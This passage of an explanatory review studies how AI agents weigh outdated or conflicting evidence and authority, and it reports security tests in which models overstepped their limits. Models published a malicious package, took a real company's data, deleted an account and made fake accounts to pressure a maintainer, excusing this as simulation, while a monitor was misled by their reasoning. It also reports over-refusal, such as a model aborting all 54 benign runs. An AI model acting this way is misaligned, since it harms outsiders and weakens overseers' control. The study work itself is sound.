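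Amazon has also not disclosed whether the tool had access to a current version of the page. If the tool had both versions, it made the kind of error measured in the experiments with old and new passages. If it had only the old one, it had nothing to weigh against it, and a date on the page might have helped only by making the engineer suspicious. The page's role is uncertain too, because advice that a tool "inferred" from a page may not appear on it. Amazon does not say which incident this was, so nobody outside the company can connect the wiki to the six-hour outage.

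### Security tests that reached real organizations

The second case is much better documented. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers ask it to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data, an exercise called capture the flag. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents across seven runs of such tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. None of the prompts listed which systems the exercise covered.

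Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected organizations, published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from doing so.

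The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

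In Anthropic's tests, the wrong information came from the prompt. In the institute's case, it came from the model's own compaction summary, which called real people "personas". The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and its system prompt described a competition but did not say that the environment was simulated.

### How the models read the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet by showing each tool result from its run, in isolation, to separate instances of the model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated only 1% as such evidence. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

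Some difference is reasonable, because the separate instances had not read the prompt and had no reason to expect a simulation. But one sentence in a prompt should count for less as results that contradict it accumulate, and here it counted for more. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions, but that figure was close to zero by the time it published the package.

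The internal research model put more effort into testing whether the internet was real. It used roughly 50,000 tokens and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence it had gathered pointed to a real system, while the model's own reasoning treated 31% that way. Later in the run, it recognized a real company's name and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

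Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. When researchers asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted the authorization, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

Outdated knowledge also played a small part. In tests based on the institute's incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of its answers, the model cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was in fact 2026. Its training had probably left it with an older idea of the date, which made the correct date look fake.

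### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted Mythos 5 from its compaction summary just before it submitted the malicious code, with a simulator in place of the outside world. They first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones, then made as many as 16 further edits indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the network was the live internet.

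The edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. The edits did change its answers to direct questions, and after about four of them it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It mostly stopped attacking only when the researchers added a section ordering it not to, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

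This was a harsh test in one respect, because the corrections appeared in the model's own notes, which have less authority than a prompt and still listed steps of the attack among the things to do next. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on scope would more usually appear in a system or user prompt.

The timing of a warning also mattered. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic ran its own replays of the institute's incident. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning about harm to real people was added to the notes beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The institute's corrections may have had so little effect because its replays began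 after the model had already acted against the maintainer.

Anthropic found the same pattern in its September replays. When a user message limiting the scope of the task was the latest item in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time. When the model had taken three turns since the message, it stopped at once 40% of the time. The message was just as authoritative and current in both cases, but in the second, the record of the model's own activity followed it.

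### When the trusted statement is wrong

In the experiments on source labels, the reference action always followed the original trusted evidence, so a model that deferred completely to that evidence would have scored perfectly. In Anthropic's tests, the same policy would have led the model to a false belief about internet access, because the prompt contradicted accurate tool results. Most rankings of sources would place the prompt above tool results, since it came from the people in charge of the exercise.

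Here too, a source's authority depends on what is being decided. The people who run an exercise can decide which systems a model may attack, but they can't disconnect a network just by saying it is disconnected. A successful connection is better evidence of the network's status than an earlier written statement. An agent should therefore take its permissions from the prompt, but correct the prompt's factual claims when it directly observes something different.

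The models could also have avoided the harm without deciding whether the internet was real. Their prompt ruled out internet access, so they had no permission to use it, and finding a connection was a sign that something had gone wrong and a good reason to stop. Treating a real company as simulated is also a much worse mistake than the reverse, because it harms people who never agreed to take part, while an agent that treats a simulated company as real may fail the exercise.

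However, an agent has to be able to stop. The internal research model's instructions became stale during its run because the environment shut down the practice machine after 24 hours, but the task still required the model to break into it. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end a task broken by such a fault, the model stopped in every replay within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone.

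### Did the models' beliefs matter?

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Perhaps the models would have pursued the task even if they had believed the targets were real, and their talk of simulation was only an excuse.

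There is considerable evidence that the models used the claim of a simulation as an excuse. The early Opus 4.6 attacked real systems without ever describing its surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, although most of the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

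But beliefs cannot have been irrelevant, because some changes to the context did stop the models. These are results from Anthropic's replays:

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
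| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Acted on the real site in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Acted on the site in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A user message prohibiting access | Never acted on the site |

With the signs in the first row, Mythos 5's output mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions did not change. A plain statement worked much better. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference, but information about permission did.

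Both explanations probably apply in part. The drive to finish the task seems to have biased how the models read the evidence, and ambiguous evidence was easier to misread in this way than a plain statement or a prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge that their evidence about its causes is indirect. Anthropic's training experiments fit this account. One version of Mythos 5 was trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the model had to accept failure. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

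It is unclear how much the false statement in Anthropic's prompts contributed. The most direct test would be to rerun the exercise with only that statement corrected, but Anthropic does not report doing so. In the institute's incident, Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion without such a statement. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation when unsure.

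The same reasoning misled a second model, which Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions with Mythos 5's reasoning included in the transcript and about 50% with the reasoning removed. The monitor apparently treated Mythos 5's own description of its surroundings as evidence about them.

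Newer models did better in simulated versions of these tests. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the institute's set of 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which may account for some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do on a real network.

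## Systems that decide what is valid before the model reads it

In Liao and colleagues' audit, models had to judge each source themselves using a written authority rule, and they applied the rule unevenly. Software can instead decide which facts are current and permitted, so that the model reads only the result or a clear status such as "superseded". CUPMEM does this by archiving old memories before a question arrives, and one harness does it by replacing a failed call with a short description. Other designs from 2026 extend the idea to version numbers, chains of dependent memories, source code and permissions.

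### Choosing the newest version in code

The simplest filter handles facts that carry a version number. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, built one for FactConsolidation's numbered facts:

1. A search retrieves text related to the question.
2. A language model picks out the statements that answer the question, with their numbers.
3. A line of Python selects the highest number and returns that statement's value.

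On questions about a single fact, the program answered 78.0% correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 94.8% with GPT-4o. The best published system reached 54%, and Mem0 reached 18%. For questions that combine several facts, the program repeats the procedure for each fact. It answered 30.2% of these correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 51.5% with GPT-4o.

The evidence for the Python step is weaker than these scores suggest. The average gain of 10.8 points, which rises to 21 on the longest list, was measured against a pipeline that used the same model and retrieval but let the model choose the answer. Reddy and Challaram acknowledge that the two pipelines also differed in their prompts, output format and sampling temperature. In a later revision of the paper, they kept the extraction step and changed only how the final answer was chosen. Using Python for that choice added 2.0 points on average and nothing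 on the longest list. Most of the gain evidently came from extracting the candidates first, after which the model could usually pick the highest number by itself.

The benchmark also penalizes systems for following its own rule that the newest statement wins. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) applied this rule with plain code, without a language model, and the code answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one had replaced. For example, a later statement changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the official answer to one question is still New Delhi. On the longest list, such questions make up a third of those that combine several facts.

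Removing old versions also doesn't ensure that a search finds all the facts a question needs. In *Contract Memory Compiler* (2026), a word-matching search over current facts found enough to answer 97.5% of questions about one fact but only 20.75% of those that combine several. One question leads from a player called Abbiati to his position, then to a sport, then to the country where the sport began. The search found the first fact but missed the last.

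### When the newest statement is the wrong one

Most real records have dates instead of serial numbers, and sorting them by date can displace relevant records. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compared several methods on 130 questions about facts that had changed. Ordinary retrieval produced outdated answers 36.1% of the time. Putting the most recent statements first reduced this to 0.8%, but the model attempted only 72 questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had displaced the ones it needed. Using a memory that tracks which fact each statement updates produced correct answers to 98.5% of the questions.

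Every change in that test was genuine, but an agent that rereads an old web page today gets an old fact with a new date. A rule that trusts the latest observation would then restore the outdated value. *TEM* (2026), another system that orders the versions of each fact, assumes that a fact has one value at a time, which is false for a person with two phone numbers. It also assumes that updates arrive in the order of the sessions, which is false when someone forwards an email from last year.

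On LongMemEval's more natural conversations, Reddy and Challaram found no clear benefit from having code choose the latest date. Accuracy on 45 questions was 57.8% with this method and 64.4% when the model decided.

### Following a change to its consequences

A rule that keeps the newest version retires only statements that have a direct replacement. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, also deal with memories that depended on the replaced statement. Their system stores memories as a network, with links that record which memories support others and which decisions used them.

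In their example, an agent arranging a trip learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January. The paper words only this piece of news, so the stored memories below are invented to match its structure:

| Stored memory | Link | Status after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | The news replaces it | Superseded |
| Hotel X suits this trip | The first memory supports it | Needs verification |
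| Stay at Hotel X | The decision used the second memory | Historical only |
| Hotel X has free parking | None | Active |

A language model first compares the news with each memory and proposes a relation, such as "update", "contradict" or "unrelated". Fixed rules then check the proposed relations, and the memory about available rooms is identified as the one to replace. The software follows the links outward from that memory and gives each memory it reaches a status based on the type of link. The parking memory stays active because it doesn't depend on room availability, even though its wording is similar to that of the replaced memory.

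PACMI keeps every memory but adjusts its retrieval score according to its status. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and 0.04 to that of a memory that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from the score of a historical memory and 0.22 from that of a superseded one. The five highest-scoring memories go into the context with their statuses. Another model call checks whether the question assumes something outdated and, if so, adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

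The test consisted of 100 cases with three questions each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the answers and also marked them:

| Method | Present state | False premise | Past state | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model rewrites memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Imitation of CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Imitation of A-MEM, which links related notes | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
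| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI made three errors and the next best method made 29, but the network of links explains little of the difference. When Wang and colleagues stopped the software from following links, errors rose from three to 11, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Without the check for outdated assumptions, PACMI got 50 of the 100 false-premise questions wrong instead of three. Each case had only six old memories, and the new information was almost always in the model's context, so the model could often work out the consequences without the links. Links might matter more in a store with thousands of entries.

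The benchmark also supplied the links, so the test does not measure whether a system could find them in ordinary text. Assigning status by link type can also produce errors. If the agent had already booked a room at Hotel X, news that the hotel is now full would not cancel the booking, but PACMI would still mark the decision as historical.

### Separate grades for evidence and freshness

This kind of filter suits code because software can detect exactly what has changed. For example, a coding agent might verify that a function matches a reference program and record the result. If a later version of the reference changes one number in a table, the project still compiles, but the recorded result may now be false.

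*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) stores each verified claim with a digest, a short code computed from the exact content the agent checked. If that content changes, the stored digest no longer matches it. The system grades each fact separately on evidence (unknown, partial or proven) and freshness (fresh or stale). A fact can be both proven and stale if the original check was sound but the source has since changed.

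In the paper's example, a price table holds a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and the agent has verified the code that reads each one. When the table changes, the agent receives the same base rate as before, so the claim about it stands. The VIP rate has changed, but the agent doesn't receive the new value. EA-Graph marks the old evidence as stale and the VIP claim as unprovable, because the agent has no evidence that could settle it. The code keeps 0.80 as the last verified value, and the agent has to report that it can't confirm the number.

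A conclusion that depends on several facts takes the weakest evidence grade among them. If any of those facts is stale, the system returns no answer and lists what the agent must recheck. The system accepts what a language model proposes as proven only after software or direct observation confirms it.

Tracking individual entries avoids many false alarms. Hsu and colleagues generated seven code bases with 96 behaviours each. After an update, checking for changes file by file flagged about 88 behaviours as suspect, although only about 17 were affected.

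Agents then had to sort old claims into unaffected, affected and unprovable. Some agents had claims tied to exact content, some had notes in ordinary prose and some had no record. With a Claude Haiku model, the agents with tied claims did best in all seven code bases (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible with seven pairs). A larger Sonnet model scored perfectly with tied claims, but it often did so without them too, so there was little room to measure a benefit. No agent in any group invented the missing content. The study tested a reduced version of the system and did not measure whether it saves time or leads to better repairs.

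### What an agent may claim from its records

Stored text can gain authority that its source never had. Suppose an agent reads an outside document that falsely says the user likes to share data publicly. A routine summary copies this into the user's profile and drops the source. Weeks later the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system to prevent such statements by controlling which records the model reads and checking the model's output before anyone receives it.

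Each record keeps its origin, its period of validity, the people and purposes it may be used for, and its role, such as an observed event, a report from someone or a guess by the model. A guess can never become an observed event, however often the agent summarizes it. Several summaries of the same document count as one source. When the agent drafts a statement about itself or the user, the software looks for records that support it and returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable". The agent may state it as a plain assertion only if the result is "supported". The software can also add that the records conflict, are stale or may not be shown to this recipient.

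The design applies the same limits to consent. Permission to share something with one coworker does not cover anyone else, access granted for a programming task does not extend to a financial audit, and a commitment made in 2024 does not support an unqualified claim about 2026. "Unknown" also has a narrow meaning, so if no record shows that a user follows a particular diet, the agent may not claim that the user does or that the user doesn't.

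The evidence so far is 24 handwritten cases, with no language model involved. The program blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and released all five supported ones. A simple memory rule released all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule based on source tags released 18. According to He and Yu, this test checks that the program follows their specification. The program does not yet enforce limits by task or relationship, so the coworker and audit rules are specified but not implemented. It also cannot extract claims from ordinary sentences, which may be the hardest part.

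### Permission that expires before the action

A permission that is valid when an agent reads it may no longer be valid when the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The files and their destination have not changed, so a check on them passes and the release goes out.

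To test how models respond, the study changed an approval or one of its conditions while agents were working on service tasks. The prompt allowed each action only while its approval and conditions held. These are the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
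| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the remaining runs. The first column overstates how often the models were at fault, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority eight times and Sonnet 5.5 nine times.

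A plain notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. But an owner can withdraw permission after the agent last checks it, so Santos-Grueiro puts the final check in the service that carries out the action. The service confirms the permission and makes the change in one uninterruptible step.

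That check has to find a single justification that meets every condition. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. A program that checks separately for a live approval and an approval of the current version will find both, because approval 3 is still live and approval 4 covers version 8. But no live approval covers version 8, so the proposed system rejects the combination. Compared with a simpler check, the system added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

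Filters that run earlier have the same gap. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, audited four language models that approve actions in self-adjusting systems and found that each gave some approvals that were no longer valid when the system used them. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on and sending the agent any relevant news until the agent can no longer revise the decision. Such mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that authority featured in only 72, and that almost none of the systems could withdraw a permission or let it expire.

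### A right answer on the wrong authority

Ordinary tests do not detect these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2. Four models acted after the permission was revoked, in all 12 of their runs. The official scorer gave every run full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) argues that an organization needs to know which authority an action rested on, as well as whether the action was correct. In one experiment, Phi-4 handled five workplace decisions three times each, using retrieved policies mixed with drafts, expired waivers and research notes. It chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that had no authority over the decision, even though the prompt told it to reject such material.

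The six runs came from the only two decisions that had no governing policy, so they provide two independent examples of the problem, not six. When the right policy was available, the model cited it properly. This pattern resembles the audit's results with missing facts.

A model can also cite a record that did not influence its decision. The experiment therefore shows that the written justification was wrong, but not that the unauthorized records affected the choice.

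A separate step for judging which records apply eliminated the bad citations when the system used it only for decisions the model had flagged. When the step ran for every decision, the model approved and cited an irrelevant exception in two of the 15 runs.

Recording the authority behind each task also saves work when a policy changes. In another of Salas's tests, a new privacy rule affected one of six completed tasks. Over three runs, a system with recorded dependencies redid three tasks, while a cautious system without them redid all 18. Both ended up with current results. Salas supplied the dependencies and told both systems about the change, so the test did not measure whether they could find either on their own.

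### What filtering costs

A filter can mark a correct fact as outdated. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a memory system records a client's budget as $30,000, receives an update to $50,000, and a week later receives a correction that the increase was a mistake. If the system overwrote the first figure, it cannot restore it. *MoM* keeps every replaced value and a record of what replaced it, so the old value can be restored if the new one is retracted. Overwriting also explains the 42% in PACMI's test, where a model that rewrote memories in place could no longer answer questions about the past.

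Strict rules can also block valid work. Salas wrote a rule that stops a decision when the file lacks a required kind of authority. On cases Salas wrote, it raised no false alarms in 120 runs. On 30 new files prepared by other AI agents, it caught all 23 incomplete files but also blocked all seven complete ones. After a repair, it accepted only three of 20 complete files in another set. The program applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule's definition of a complete file did not fit files written by other agents.

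A rule can also be too broad. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of a whole record, changing a field the agent had never read caused refusals in all five models. Letting the model decide when to refuse doesn't necessarily reduce needless refusals. In a test where models could only commit or abort, GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 runs in which nothing was wrong, citing a need to check again.

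Somebody has to supply the information these filters use. PACMI needs links between memories, and the check at the moment of action needs a list of every fact an approval depends on. An unauthorized action can pass if the list omits one of these facts, and valid actions fail the check if it includes an irrelevant one. People don't always agree on such judgments, as the annotators' disagreements in Liao and colleagues' audit showed.

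Most of the designs also use a language model inside the filter. Reddy and Challaram use one to find candidate statements, and PACMI uses one to decide what a piece of news replaces. If the model makes a mistake, the fixed rules apply it consistently. In Salas's system, for example, the software checks that the model chose from the retrieved records but not whether the chosen record applies, which is why it accepted the irrelevant exception. The added model calls also cost money. PACMI made 400 calls for its 300 questions, four times as many as the imitation of CUPMEM.

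Mem0 uses a language model to decide whether each new statement should add a memory, replace one, delete one or change nothing. Murshed told it first that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, then that he rides for TotalEnergies. Version 0.1.118 correctly replaced the first statement with the second. Murshed reports results by version because the outcome depends on which one is installed, so updating the library may change which facts the agent treats as current.
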